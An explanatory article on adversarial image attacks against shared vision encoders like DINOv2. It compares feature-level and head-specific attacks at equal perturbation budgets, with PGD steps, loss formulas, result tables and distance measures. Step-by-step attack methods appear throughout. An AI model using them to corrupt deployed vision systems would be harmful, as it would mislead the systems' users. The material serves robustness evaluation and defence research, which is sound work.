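# Comparing task-specific and task-agnostic adversarial attacks at an equal perturbation budget

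## Attacks on a shared encoder and attacks on a single task

An adversarial attack on a vision system is a small, deliberate change to an image that makes the system's output wrong. Many vision systems now use a large pretrained network, the encoder (or backbone), to turn the image into numerical features, and a small network, the task head, to turn those features into an answer. Several heads can share one encoder. A task-specific attack optimises the change to make one head's answer wrong. A task-agnostic attack optimises it to distort the encoder's features, without using any head.

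### One image, one encoder, several heads

DINOv2, which Meta released in 2023, is a typical shared encoder. It is a vision transformer, a type of network that cuts an image into square patches and processes them together. Its developers trained it on images without human labels, a method called self-supervision. The smallest version has about 21 million parameters and uses patches of 14 by 14 pixels.

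DINOv2 divides a 224 × 224 pixel photograph, say of a bicycle leaning against an Oxford college, into 16 × 16 = 256 patches. It outputs a vector of 384 numbers for each patch (a patch token) and one more for the whole image (the class token). A classifier can be a single linear layer that maps these features to "bicycle". A segmenter has to label every pixel. The segmenter in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2024) uses one linear layer to turn each patch token into class scores, then interpolates the coarse map to the size of the image. A retrieval index needs no trained head. It stores the feature vectors of a photo collection and ranks them by their similarity to the query's vector, so other photographs of the same college should come first.

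Accuracy, the score for classification, is the share of images labelled correctly. Mean intersection over union (mIoU), the score for segmentation, is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the area they cover together, averaged over classes. Mean average precision (mAP), the score for retrieval, is higher when relevant images appear earlier in the ranking. On unaltered images, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, measured 94.9% accuracy and 79.3% mIoU for the small DINOv2 on the Pascal VOC dataset, and 84.5% mAP on the easy queries of a dataset of Oxford buildings.

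### What the attacker knows and wants

The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes an adversarial example as a modified sample that stays close to the original by some distance measure but changes the model's prediction. It classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing but may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between.

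The labels "white-box" and "black-box" fit a system with a shared encoder badly, because the attacker may know one part fully and the other not at all. *PA-Attack* (2026), which attacks only the vision encoder of a vision-language model, describes its setting as "gray-box". *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) calls an attack on a known encoder "white-box" even though the attack doesn't use the head, and reserves "black-box" for an encoder that the attacker cannot inspect. It is clearest to state the attacker's access to each part separately. *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning* (Zhe, Nagaike and colleagues, 2024) does this, giving the attacker full access to the encoder, some access to the visible heads, and none to the head under attack. Readers of a published comparison should check which parts of the system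 "white-box" covers.

Attacks can also be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the answer the attacker chose. When the attack is on the encoder, an untargeted attack moves the features far from their original values, and a targeted attack moves them towards a chosen point. Most work comparing task-specific and task-agnostic attacks uses untargeted ones, though *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) covers a targeted attack on ten pretrained encoders.

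The perturbation budget limits how much an attacker can change an image. Without it, every attack would succeed trivially, since the attacker could replace the photograph with a different one. Under the most common measure, the L-infinity norm, a budget of epsilon = 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, so a value of 100 can end anywhere between 92 and 108. Other measures, such as the mean squared change, limit the change across the image as a whole.

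### The two attacks as optimisation problems

Write x₀ for the clean image, x for the altered one, f for the encoder, g for a task head, d for the distance measure and ε for the budget. The task-specific attack is then:

maximise L(g(f(x)), c₀) over x, subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ ε

Here L is the task loss, which grows as the head's output moves away from the reference answer c₀. Zhe and colleagues use the true label as c₀. Pulfer and colleagues use the system's own answer on the clean image, so their attacker doesn't need labels. The two choices are the same whenever the system answers correctly on the clean image.

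For classification, the usual task loss is cross-entropy, which is large when the head gives the correct class a low probability. A common alternative is the margin between the probability of the original class and that of the most probable other class. The attacker lowers this margin, and the prediction changes once it drops below zero. For segmentation, the loss is cross-entropy averaged over pixels. Kowalczuk and colleagues use a refinement called SegPGD, which starts with all the weight on pixels that the head still labels correctly and then shifts weight linearly to the others, so that the attack does not waste its early steps on pixels that are already wrong.

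The task-agnostic attack drops g and c₀. It has two common forms:

minimise cos(f(x) − μ, f(x₀) − μ) over x, subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ ε

maximise ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖₂ over x, subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ ε

The cosine form, which Pulfer and colleagues use, measures only the angle between the attacked and the clean features. It equals 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vector μ is a mean feature vector, explained below. The L2 form, which Kowalczuk and colleagues use, measures the straight-line distance, so it also grows when the features become longer without changing direction.

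The two families overlap in retrieval. A retrieval index has no labels and compares feature vectors directly, so the natural task loss is already a loss on features. Belousov and colleagues use the negative cosine between clean and attacked features as their retrieval loss, then use the same loss to attack the encoder of a captioning model, where they call it "task-agnostic".

Both problems can also be turned round: fix the amount of damage and look for the smallest change that causes it. Pulfer and colleagues prefer the fixed budget because it makes attacks easier to compare fairly. (One sentence of their paper states the reverse problem where it means this one, but their algorithm enforces a budget.)

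### Projected gradient descent, step by step

The standard solver for both problems is projected gradient descent (PGD), which the literature credits to Madry and colleagues. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, write one iteration as

x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇L))

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the permitted set. In full, the attacker proceeds as follows:

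1. Start from the clean image, or from a copy with a little random noise inside the budget.
2. Run the current image through the network and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives for every pixel value the direction of change that raises the loss.
4. Move every pixel value by α in that direction (or in the opposite direction, if the aim is to minimise).
5. Return any value that has left the budget to its edge, and any value outside the valid pixel range to that range.
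6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times, then round to whole pixel levels and save the image.

The two attacks differ only at step 2. The task-specific attack passes the image through the encoder and head and computes the task loss, while the task-agnostic attack passes it through the encoder alone and compares its features with those of the clean image. In Kowalczuk and colleagues' classification set-up, both attacks have a budget of 8/255, a step size of 2/255, 20 steps and a random start, and differ only in the loss. With these settings, a pixel value of 100 can reach 108 in four steps from the clean image, and the projection cancels a fifth step in the same direction.

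A feature attack that starts exactly at the clean image has no direction for its first step, because the gradient of its loss is zero there. The cosine between attacked and clean features is at its maximum of 1, and the squared L2 distance is at its minimum of 0. A task loss generally does have a nonzero gradient at the clean image. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018), in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*, therefore add random noise before the first iteration to create an initial difference that the attack can enlarge. The algorithm that Pulfer and colleagues print starts at the clean image and uses the gradient itself rather than its sign. As printed, it would not move, so presumably their code differs from it or rounding error produces the first step. Anyone who reimplements the comparison should give both attacks the same random start.

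### Which features to distort

"The encoder's features" is ambiguous for a vision transformer, because the attack loss can use the class token, the patch tokens or both. The class token summarises the image and suits classification, while the patch tokens keep the spatial detail needed for segmentation. Kowalczuk and colleagues attack the class token when they test classification, and the patch tokens when they test segmentation or depth estimation. This makes sense if the aim is a strong attack on each task, but it uses some knowledge of the task and produces two different images, one for each type of token. Pulfer and colleagues try all three options and test each on both classification and segmentation. In their tests the patch tokens were the best target for both tasks, so the best target depends less on the task than Kowalczuk and colleagues' choice of tokens suggests.

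The strength of an attack also depends on which layer it targets. In an ablation on the small DINOv2, which has 12 layers, Pulfer and colleagues attacked the class token at each layer in turn. Classification accuracy was 96.3% on clean images, 91.1% when they attacked layer 6, and 7.5% when they attacked the last layer. They don't explain why attacks on the middle layers are weak, but the strength of the attack on the last layer is to be expected, since the heads take their input from it.

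An attacker can also target more than the output tokens. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) add a loss on attention, the weights a transformer uses to mix information between patches. They report that attacks on attention work better against captioning, segmentation and depth estimation, while attacks on the final features work better against classification and retrieval. So "task-agnostic" describes the information the attacker uses, and a task-agnostic attack can still damage some tasks more than others.

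The vector μ in the cosine loss is the average feature vector over a set of training images. The attacker subtracts it from both the clean and the attacked features, a step known as mean-centring, because the features of some encoders share a large component. Suppose two images have the features (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine is 0.98, which suggests near-identical images, though they differ in the only coordinate that varies. Subtracting the mean (10, 0) gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. Without centring, an attacker would put effort into rotating the shared component, which carries no information about the particular image.

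In practice, centring strengthens the attack only modestly. Pulfer and colleagues ran their attack with and without centring on four encoders, using a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Centring lowered accuracy under attack for every encoder, but by at most three percentage points (from 9.2% to 6.2%, for MAE). For DINOv2, accuracy fell from 0.4% to 0.2%. The L2 loss needs no centring, because μ cancels when one feature vector is subtracted from the other.

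### From feature attacks to foundation models

Attacks on a network's features are older than the encoders that now make them important. In 2017 Mopuri, Garg and Babu trained a single perturbation, for use on any image, to inflate the activations inside a network. In 2018 Naseer and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each image, maximising the difference between clean and attacked features at one layer of VGG-16, a classification network. They used no labels and a budget of 16 of 255 levels. The resulting images also worked against networks built for other tasks, cutting a segmentation network's pixel accuracy from 79.7% to 32.6% and an object detector's detection score from 53.8% to 5.2%. In 2020 Kim and colleagues brought label-free attacks to self-supervised encoders in order to make the encoders more robust. They perturbed images so that the encoder's features no longer matched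 those of another view of the same image, then trained the encoder on the perturbed images. Kowalczuk and colleagues cite that work as a source of their *EmbedAttack*, which Silva and colleagues call the first task-agnostic attack on vision transformer backbones. Pulfer and colleagues present task-agnostic attacks as a new type, but Naseer and colleagues had attacked features without labels, and across tasks, seven years earlier. The novelty is mainly in the setting, which combines large public encoders, many downstream tasks and a direct comparison with task-specific attacks at the same budget.

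That setting is what gives the comparison practical weight. Zhe and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a pretrained model is laborious and expensive, so many developers leave the encoder as they downloaded it and train only the heads. The attacker can download the same encoder. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes an attacker of this kind, who uses a public encoder to craft images against any downstream model built on it. Belousov and colleagues call the shared encoder a "single point of failure". (Full fine-tuning changes the picture: Pulfer and colleagues found that it blunts both kinds of attack.)

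If an attack on the features alone does nearly as much damage as an attack through the head, a developer gains little by keeping the head secret. If it does much less, a test that relies on the feature attack will overstate the system's security. Kowalczuk and colleagues found a large gap between the two attacks when they fine-tuned a DINO encoder, the predecessor of DINOv2, to resist attacks on its features. Its classification accuracy on the CIFAR-10 dataset was 73% under the feature attack but 2% under the task-specific attack with the same budget and number of steps.

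## What an equal-budget comparison can show

Pulfer and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack directly on two sizes of DINOv2, the small version (ViT-S) and a base version with 85 million parameters (ViT-B). They kept each encoder frozen and trained a classification head and a segmentation head on the Pascal VOC dataset. They then ran five attacks on the validation images. Three were task-agnostic, aimed at the class token, the patch tokens or both. The other two were task-specific, one for each head. All five had the same target distortion, a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 40 dB. PSNR is a logarithmic measure of the mean squared pixel change, and higher values mean less distortion. At 40 dB the root-mean-square change is about 2.5 levels on the 0 to 255 scale.

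The table gives the performance of both heads under each attack, with the relative efficiency in brackets.

| Encoder | Attack | Type | Classification accuracy, % | Segmentation mIoU, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | None | – | 96.3 (0%) | 81.4 (0%) |
| ViT-S | Class token | Task-agnostic | 7.9 (92%) | 19.2 (86%) |
| ViT-S | Patch tokens | Task-agnostic | 0.1 (100%) | 11.6 (97%) |
| ViT-S | Class and patch tokens | Task-agnostic | 2.0 (98%) | 13.3 (94%) |
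| ViT-S | Classification | Task-specific | 0.0 (100%) | 19.8 (85%) |
| ViT-S | Segmentation | Task-specific | 40.6 (58%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| ViT-B | None | – | 97.0 (0%) | 80.8 (0%) |
| ViT-B | Class token | Task-agnostic | 11.8 (88%) | 23.5 (80%) |
| ViT-B | Patch tokens | Task-agnostic | 0.0 (100%) | 7.5 (102%) |
| ViT-B | Class and patch tokens | Task-agnostic | 2.1 (98%) | 11.8 (96%) |
| ViT-B | Classification | Task-specific | 0.0 (100%) | 14.1 (93%) |
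| ViT-B | Segmentation | Task-specific | 43.9 (55%) | 8.9 (100%) |

Relative efficiency is the performance drop that an attack causes, as a percentage of the drop that the task-specific attack on the same task causes:

η = 100 × (performance under the attack − clean performance) / (performance under the task-specific attack − clean performance)

On ViT-S segmentation, the class-token attack lowers mIoU from a clean value of 81.4 to 19.2, and the reference segmentation attack lowers it to 9.2. The class-token attack's relative efficiency is (19.2 − 81.4)/(9.2 − 81.4) = 62.2/72.2, or 86%. A score of 100% means only that an attack matches the reference, not that the system fails completely, since the reference here still leaves an mIoU of 9.2.

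### Do task-specific attacks stay on their own task?

Pulfer and colleagues conclude from these results that task-specific attacks do more damage to the task they target but transfer poorly to other tasks, whereas task-agnostic attacks harm both tasks equally. Their example of poor transfer is the segmentation attack, which cuts classification accuracy only by about half (relative efficiencies of 58% and 55%).

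The classification attack doesn't fit that description. Its relative efficiency on segmentation is 85% for ViT-S and 93% for ViT-B. On ViT-B it reduces segmentation mIoU to 14.1, compared with 23.5 for the task-agnostic attack on the class token. The patch-token attack is still the most effective across tasks on both encoders. However, the evidence that task-specific attacks transfer poorly to other tasks comes from only one of the two task-specific attacks, in one direction.

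The design of the heads may explain the difference. In their experiments on transfer between encoders, Pulfer and colleagues attach the class token to every patch token before passing them to the segmentation head. If the segmentation head in this comparison has the same design, an attack that moves the class token alters the head's input at every patch. Their example images are consistent with this. The classification attack often left the object's outline nearly intact and changed only its label. That is enough to ruin the mIoU, because a perfectly outlined horse labeled "cow" has no overlap with the "horse" class. The segmentation attack failed to change the predicted class in three of six examples. A segmentation head that uses only patch tokens might produce different results, so a claim about an attack's reach should include a description of the heads.

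### An ideal task-specific attack cannot lose on its own metric

The other conclusion, that task-specific attacks are stronger on their own task, needs no experiment if the attacks are ideal. Let S be the set of images within the budget, and let D(x) be the damage that image x does to the task, measured by the task's own metric. An ideal task-specific attacker finds the image x* in S for which D is largest. A task-agnostic attacker finds some other image xₐ by looking only at the features. If both attackers obey the same constraint, xₐ is also in S, so

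D(x*) ≥ D(xₐ)

The proof makes no assumption about the encoder, the head or the way the attacker found xₐ. It applies equally to an image made against a different task. It also holds for every image separately, so an unlucky choice of test images can't reverse it. (Evaluators usually compute mIoU from pixel counts pooled over the whole test set. In that case the same argument applies to the complete set of attacked images.)

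An experiment can add the size of the gap, which is how much an attacker gains by knowing the head. But real attackers run a limited number of gradient steps on an imperfect loss, so the measured gap also depends on how far each attack falls short of the optimum. Sometimes the task-agnostic attack even appears stronger. On ViT-B, the patch-token attack reduces segmentation mIoU to 7.5, while the segmentation attack reduces it to 8.9, which gives the patch-token attack a relative efficiency of 102%. A value above 100% can result from a weak reference attack, a mismatch between its loss and the metric, or unequal constraints.

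Several of Pulfer and colleagues' results suggest that their reference attacks were weak. For the segmentation attack on ViT-S, they report an mIoU of 9.2 in one place and 11.8 in another, both at 40 dB, which is a larger difference than the one behind the 102%. On the ten-class subset of ImageNet, the task-agnostic attack left DINOv2 with 0.2% accuracy, while the classification attack left it with 4.4%. They also attacked iBOT, another self-supervised encoder, at 32 dB, which allows more than six times the mean squared change of 40 dB. PGD on the features cut accuracy to 0.1%, but PGD on the classification loss cut it only to 5.5%. With two other solvers, attacking the features also left lower accuracy than attacking the classification loss, at 5.1% against 5.5% and 0.5% against 2.5%. Pulfer and colleagues describe the task-agnostic attack as superior for classification with DINOv2, but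 given the ordering result, the better reading is that their classification attack was not as strong as it could have been.

A mismatch between the loss and the metric may be part of the reason. The task loss uses the system's own answer as its reference, not the true label. When that answer is wrong, the attack pushes the system away from it and may push it onto the right one. Clean accuracy on the ten-class set was 90.5%, so almost a tenth of the images could behave this way, more than enough to account for the remaining 4.4%. This is a conjecture, and the classification attack on Pascal VOC, which reached 0.0%, shows no sign of the effect.

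The mismatch is easier to see in segmentation, where the usual loss averages over pixels and mIoU averages over classes. In *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) attacked a segmentation network on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, with a budget of 4/255. A hundred steps of PGD lowered mIoU from 48.6 to 10.2, while a hundred steps of Houdini, an attack designed to target the metric, lowered it to 5.0. By comparison, raising the number of PGD steps from 10 to 100 lowered mIoU by only about three points.

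Pulfer and colleagues note that clipping and rounding can leave an image slightly above or below the target distortion, so the constraints may have been unequal. They don't report the distortion each attack reached, so readers can't tell which of the three causes produced the 102%.

### Strengthening the reference

An evaluator can guard against a weak reference by giving the task-specific attack the task-agnostic image as an extra starting point:

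1. Run the task-agnostic attack and save its image.
2. Run the task-specific attack from its usual random start.
3. Run the task-specific attack again, this time from the task-agnostic image, with the budget still measured from the clean image.
4. Score all three saved images with the task's metric, and use the most damaging one as the reference.

The evaluator has to keep the task-agnostic image among the candidates, because fixed-size gradient steps can overshoot and leave the image less damaging than it started. With this rule, relative efficiency on classification can't exceed 100%. For pooled mIoU, choosing image by image doesn't quite guarantee this limit, so the evaluator should also score complete sets of images and keep the most damaging set.

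This reference uses more computation than the task-agnostic attack and also uses its result. That is fair because the reference represents what an attacker can do with both the head and the encoder, and such an attacker can always run the feature attack first. The result of step 2 is worth publishing too, because it shows how far the ordinary task-specific attack fell short.

### Strength, reach and damage to every task

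People who call a comparison "fair" may have any of three questions in mind, and each needs a different baseline:

- Strength: how much damage does the attack do to one known task? The baseline is the strongest available attack on that task.
- Reach: how much damage does it do to a task whose head the attacker has never seen? The baseline is an attack through some other head that the attacker does know.
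- Joint damage: how much damage does a single image do to all the tasks? The baseline is an attack on all the heads together.

Zhe and colleagues provide a good test of reach. They trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional encoder, with linear heads for five yes-or-no attributes of faces (such as "smiling" or "black hair") and, in a separate system, three attributes of clothes. They hid each attribute in turn and attacked each of the others with a budget of 8/255, in what they call a cross-task attack. They reported the average over the visible tasks, because an attacker who can't see the hidden task can't know which visible one is the best stand-in. They also ran two feature attacks, one using the L2 loss and the other flattening the feature map by reducing its standard deviation.

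Average accuracy on the five facial attributes fell from 90.4% to 63.7% under the cross-task attack, and to 64.0% and 60.0% under the two feature attacks. On the three clothing attributes, it fell from 79.5% to 48.3% under the cross-task attack, and to 42.0% and 38.2% under the feature attacks. Both feature attacks lowered accuracy more than the cross-task attack on clothing, but only one did on faces, and by only 3.7 percentage points. Zhe and colleagues note that cross-task attacks work better when the tasks are similar. That may be why the cross-task attack compared better with the feature attacks on faces, where wearing lipstick, for instance, is strongly related to gender.

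An attack's reach across tasks also depends on what the tasks share. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that attacking a detection model left a segmentation model relatively unaffected, and vice versa. If the two models do not share an encoder, this result is expected and provides little evidence about systems that do share one.

Not every attacker wants to damage many tasks. *Stealthy Multi-Task Adversarial Attacks* (2024) aims to damage one task while preserving the rest, and Zhe and colleagues have a similar aim for their method. For such an attacker, a feature attack's damage to every task is a defect because it makes the attack easier to notice.

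### The missing baseline

For joint damage, the natural baseline is an attacker who knows every head and maximises a weighted sum of the task losses:

maximise Σᵢ λᵢ Lᵢ(gᵢ(f(x)), cᵢ) over x, subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ ε

Here gᵢ, Lᵢ and cᵢ are the head, loss and reference answer for task i, and λᵢ is its weight. The solver is PGD as before, with one pass through the encoder and all the heads at each step.

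Pulfer and colleagues show that one task-agnostic image does more damage across two tasks than an image optimised for only one of them. This is fair evidence about how well each attack carries across tasks. It doesn't show that the task-agnostic feature attack is the best way to damage both, because the comparison doesn't include an attack with both tasks in its loss. That baseline may be rare because few people have studied the problem. *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes work on attacking multi-task models as scarce. But the baseline isn't difficult to run. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* uses PGD on the plain sum of the detection and segmentation losses, and reports substantial damage to both tasks.

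The ordering result carries over to this case in a limited form. If the evaluator fixes a single measure of total damage in advance, such as the average drop in performance over the tasks, an ideal attacker who knows all the heads can do at least as much total damage as the task-agnostic attacker. On any individual task, however, either attacker may do more damage, because the one who knows all the heads may give up some damage on one task to gain more on another.

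The evaluator has to choose the weights carefully because the losses have different units. A loss with a large gradient dominates the sum, which makes the joint attack in effect a single-task attack. Mao and colleagues had a similar problem when they added depth estimation to a set of tasks. Depth has no upper limit, and they believe its large range of values produced unusually large gradients. Dividing each task's gradient by its length before adding them up is a simple precaution. The evaluator can also start the joint attack from the task-agnostic image and from each single-task image, and keep the result that does the most total damage.

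One published result seems to contradict the ordering. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2020) report in *Multi-Task Adversarial Attack* that attacking several tasks together gave better attacks than the single-task version of their method. But they train a network to generate the perturbations, with one part shared by all tasks and a separate decoder for each, instead of optimising a perturbation for each image. The shared part probably learns more from several tasks than from one, which would explain the result. In that case the gain comes from a better-trained generator, and an ideal single-task attack would still be at least as strong.

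### Why more tasks make a joint attack harder

Mao and colleagues studied what happens to a joint attack as the number of tasks grows. They approximate the largest rise in a loss that a very small perturbation can cause as the size of the perturbation times the length of the loss's gradient with respect to the image. For the average of M task losses, that gradient is the average of the M task gradients. If the task gradients point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, so their average is shorter than a typical task gradient. If they are independent, with zero mean and the same distribution, the average's length shrinks in proportion to 1/√M.

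Real tasks are correlated, and Mao and colleagues also give a general formula for that case. When every pair of tasks has the same correlation ρ, it simplifies to

√((1 + (M − 1)ρ)/M)

For four tasks, this comes to 0.5 if ρ = 0, 0.79 if ρ = 0.5, and 1 if ρ = 1. An attacker facing four unrelated tasks (ρ = 0) can therefore raise their average loss by only half as much as a single-task attacker can raise one loss. The total rise over the four tasks is still twice the single-task attacker's, so attacking all four is "harder" only in the sense that it does less damage per task.

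The assumptions are fairly strong. Mao and colleagues justify the zero mean by saying the model has converged, but convergence brings the average gradient with respect to the network's weights to zero, not the gradient with respect to the image. The approximation also holds only for very small perturbations.

The paper's most informative experiment uses a single pretrained segmentation network, so only the attack changes. Each output pixel counts as a task, and the attack targets random subsets of the pixels. As the subsets grew, the joint gradient became shorter and accuracy under attack rose. Accuracy rose fastest while the subsets were small, when their pixels tend to be far apart and therefore less correlated.

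In other experiments they trained networks on more tasks and attacked all the tasks at once. On Cityscapes, a network trained only for segmentation kept an mIoU of 15.8 under PGD, while one trained for segmentation, depth and image reconstruction kept 16.4. The depth error under attack was 6.81 for a depth-only network and 5.81 for the three-task network. These gains are modest, and they combine the effects of attacking more tasks and training on more tasks. The training effect is also disputed. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, found that blindly adding auxiliary tasks gives a false sense of robustness, and that the choice of tasks matters.

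With a frozen public encoder, the training effect disappears because adding a head doesn't change the encoder. Gradient cancellation still affects the joint attack, which must combine another gradient for each new head, while the task-agnostic image stays the same. The joint attack's advantage should therefore shrink as the number of unrelated tasks grows, and a result obtained with two heads may not hold for ten.

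The advantage of a task-specific attack disappears in the limiting case where the heads are linear and their weights are random and independent, with zero mean and variance σ². A change Δz in the features changes the output of a head with weights w by w · Δz, and the expected square of this change is σ²‖Δz‖². Averaged over all such heads, the most damaging image is therefore the one whose features have moved furthest, which the L2 feature attack searches for. But trained heads give more weight to the feature directions that matter for their tasks, so an attacker who knows those directions can concentrate the budget on them.

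## Choosing a distance measure and equalising the distortion

An ideal task-specific attack can't do worse than a task-agnostic one on the metric it optimises, as long as both obey the same constraint. Giving both the same budget doesn't guarantee that they do, because the constraint also depends on the distance measure, where in the pipeline the evaluator applies it, and whether it must hold for every image or only on average.

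### Five measures

The perturbation is δ = x − x₀, and N is the number of colour values in the image (3 × height × width). Colour values run from 0 to 1, so one level of an 8-bit image is 1/255.

The L-infinity norm, max |δᵢ|, does not depend on how many values change, so an image with one value altered by 8 levels is at the same distance from the original as an image with every value altered by 8 levels.

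The L2 norm is √(Σ δᵢ²). It limits the total change and lets the attacker spend it anywhere.

PSNR is the L2 norm adjusted for the size of the image and put on a logarithmic scale:

MSE = ‖δ‖₂² / N

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1/MSE)

At a PSNR of 40 dB, the mean squared error (MSE) is 0.0001 for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. In a 224 × 224 image, the attacker could use up this budget by changing every value by 2.55 levels on the 0–255 scale, or by changing only five pixels from black to white. None of the three measures depends on where in the image the changes fall.

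The structural similarity index (SSIM) does. It compares the two images in small windows, a and b:

SSIM = (2μₐμ_b + C₁)(2σₐ_b + C₂) / ((μₐ² + μ_b² + C₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + C₂))

Here μ is a window's mean, σ² its variance, σₐ_b the covariance between the windows, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the fraction stable. The score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1. Noise on a blank wall lowers SSIM a lot because the wall has almost no variance, while the same noise in foliage lowers it much less. SSIM barely changes when brightness shifts uniformly. Raising every value of a mid-grey image by 8 levels gives a PSNR of only 30.1 dB but an SSIM of about 0.998.

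Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes two images through a pretrained network such as AlexNet and compares their features at several layers. It multiplies the squared differences by weights fitted to human judgements of similarity, then adds them up. Identical images score 0. Because LPIPS is a neural network, an attacker might be able to fool it too. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) examines this possibility.

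LPIPS is also a poor fit for this comparison because it measures a distance between network features, and a task-agnostic attack tries to maximise such a distance. If AlexNet and the encoder under attack respond to similar patterns, the task-agnostic image will probably have a higher LPIPS than a task-specific image with the same pixel change. An LPIPS budget would then allow the task-agnostic attack a smaller pixel change because it succeeds in changing features. LPIPS is therefore more useful as a reported figure than as the constraint.

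### Do equal norms look equally altered?

Common distance measures mostly don't match human judgements of how different two images look. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) describes an experiment on which altered images people find just noticeably different from the original. Pixel norms, 1 − SSIM and norms of a network's features all failed to match the human judgements. The 3-norm, which lies between L2 and L-infinity, came closest, but still with significant variability. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) also start from the poor match between norms and human judgement. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, they collected human ratings of adversarial images and tested fifteen image-fidelity metrics as replacements for norms.

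*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports stronger evidence for LPIPS. Its human study covered five conventional kinds of attack and two that use LPIPS as their limit, each at three strengths. LPIPS computed on AlexNet correlated well with how easily people spotted the altered images. This needn't contradict the 2019 result for network features, because LPIPS, unlike a plain feature norm, has weights fitted to human judgements.

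The mismatch arises partly because the eye notices a perturbation more easily on flat areas than on textured ones. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) therefore scales each pixel's perturbation by an estimate of the smallest visible change there, and allows more change in blue than in red or green. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) also points out that a slight rotation or shift is almost invisible but produces a large norm. LPIPS has a similar problem. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), attacks at 8/255 had a mean LPIPS of 0.067, while a harmless two-pixel crop and resize had 0.074.

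One attack can be more visible than another with the same epsilon. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports a study in which ten people viewed 40 images, ten from each of four attacks on vision-language models, all with a budget of 16 levels. Participants had to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack (AnyAttack), 54% from another (SSA-CWA), and about 30% from each of the remaining two. Since everyone had to choose half the images, these figures show the attacks' relative visibility, not how often people would notice them unprompted. In a separate test that mixed images from one of the less visible attacks with clean images, people identified 42% of the attacked images at 16 levels and 27.4% at 8 levels.

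At small budgets the difference may not matter to a human observer. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared original and perturbed photographs of faces side by side and did no better than chance at 4/255, though this result covers only one attack on one kind of image. An evaluator running a similar test could borrow the design of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), which recruited 330 people and included each image in a clean version and at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. The clean versions also let the evaluator count false alarms.

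Even for a single dataset and a single epsilon, the distortion varies a great deal between images. *RAID* (2025), a set of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, gives the mean and standard deviation at three budgets:

| Epsilon | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 ± 0.07 | 0.85 ± 0.07 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 ± 0.13 | 0.63 ± 0.12 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 ± 0.16 | 0.47 ± 0.13 |

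At 8/255 the standard deviation of LPIPS is almost as large as its mean.

How a perturbation is spread across an image's values matters even when its total size doesn't change. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) studies attacks with a limit on the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. These attacks tend to make large changes to a few values. Adding a cap of 4/255 on each change lowered one attack's success rate on an ImageNet classifier only from 89.43% to 85.51%, and it brought the images closer to the originals on learned perceptual measures.

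A norm is still an adequate constraint for measuring how much an attacker gains by knowing the task head, because it restricts both attackers in the same way. A claim that two attacks are equally hard to notice also needs perceptual evidence.

### From epsilon to PSNR

If no value changes by more than ε, no squared change exceeds ε², and neither does their mean. So MSE ≤ ε², which gives

PSNR ≥ 20 log₁₀(1/ε)

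The two sides are equal when every value moves by the full ε. The table lists this minimum PSNR, the PSNR when the root-mean-square change is half of ε, and the largest possible L2 norm for a 224 × 224 image.

| Epsilon | Minimum PSNR, dB | PSNR at half of epsilon, dB | Maximum L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 24.0 | 30.1 | 24.3 |
| 8/255 | 30.1 | 36.1 | 12.2 |
| 4/255 | 36.1 | 42.1 | 6.1 |
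| 3/255 | 38.6 | 44.6 | 4.6 |
| 2/255 | 42.1 | 48.1 | 3.0 |

PGD with sign steps pushes many values to the edge of the permitted range, but a value whose gradient keeps changing sign ends up somewhere in the middle. How many values reach the edge depends on the loss, the step size and the number of steps. If two attacks both have an epsilon of 8/255, but one changes every value by the full 8/255 and the other has a root-mean-square change of half that, their PSNRs are 30.1 and 36.1 dB, a fourfold difference in mean squared error.

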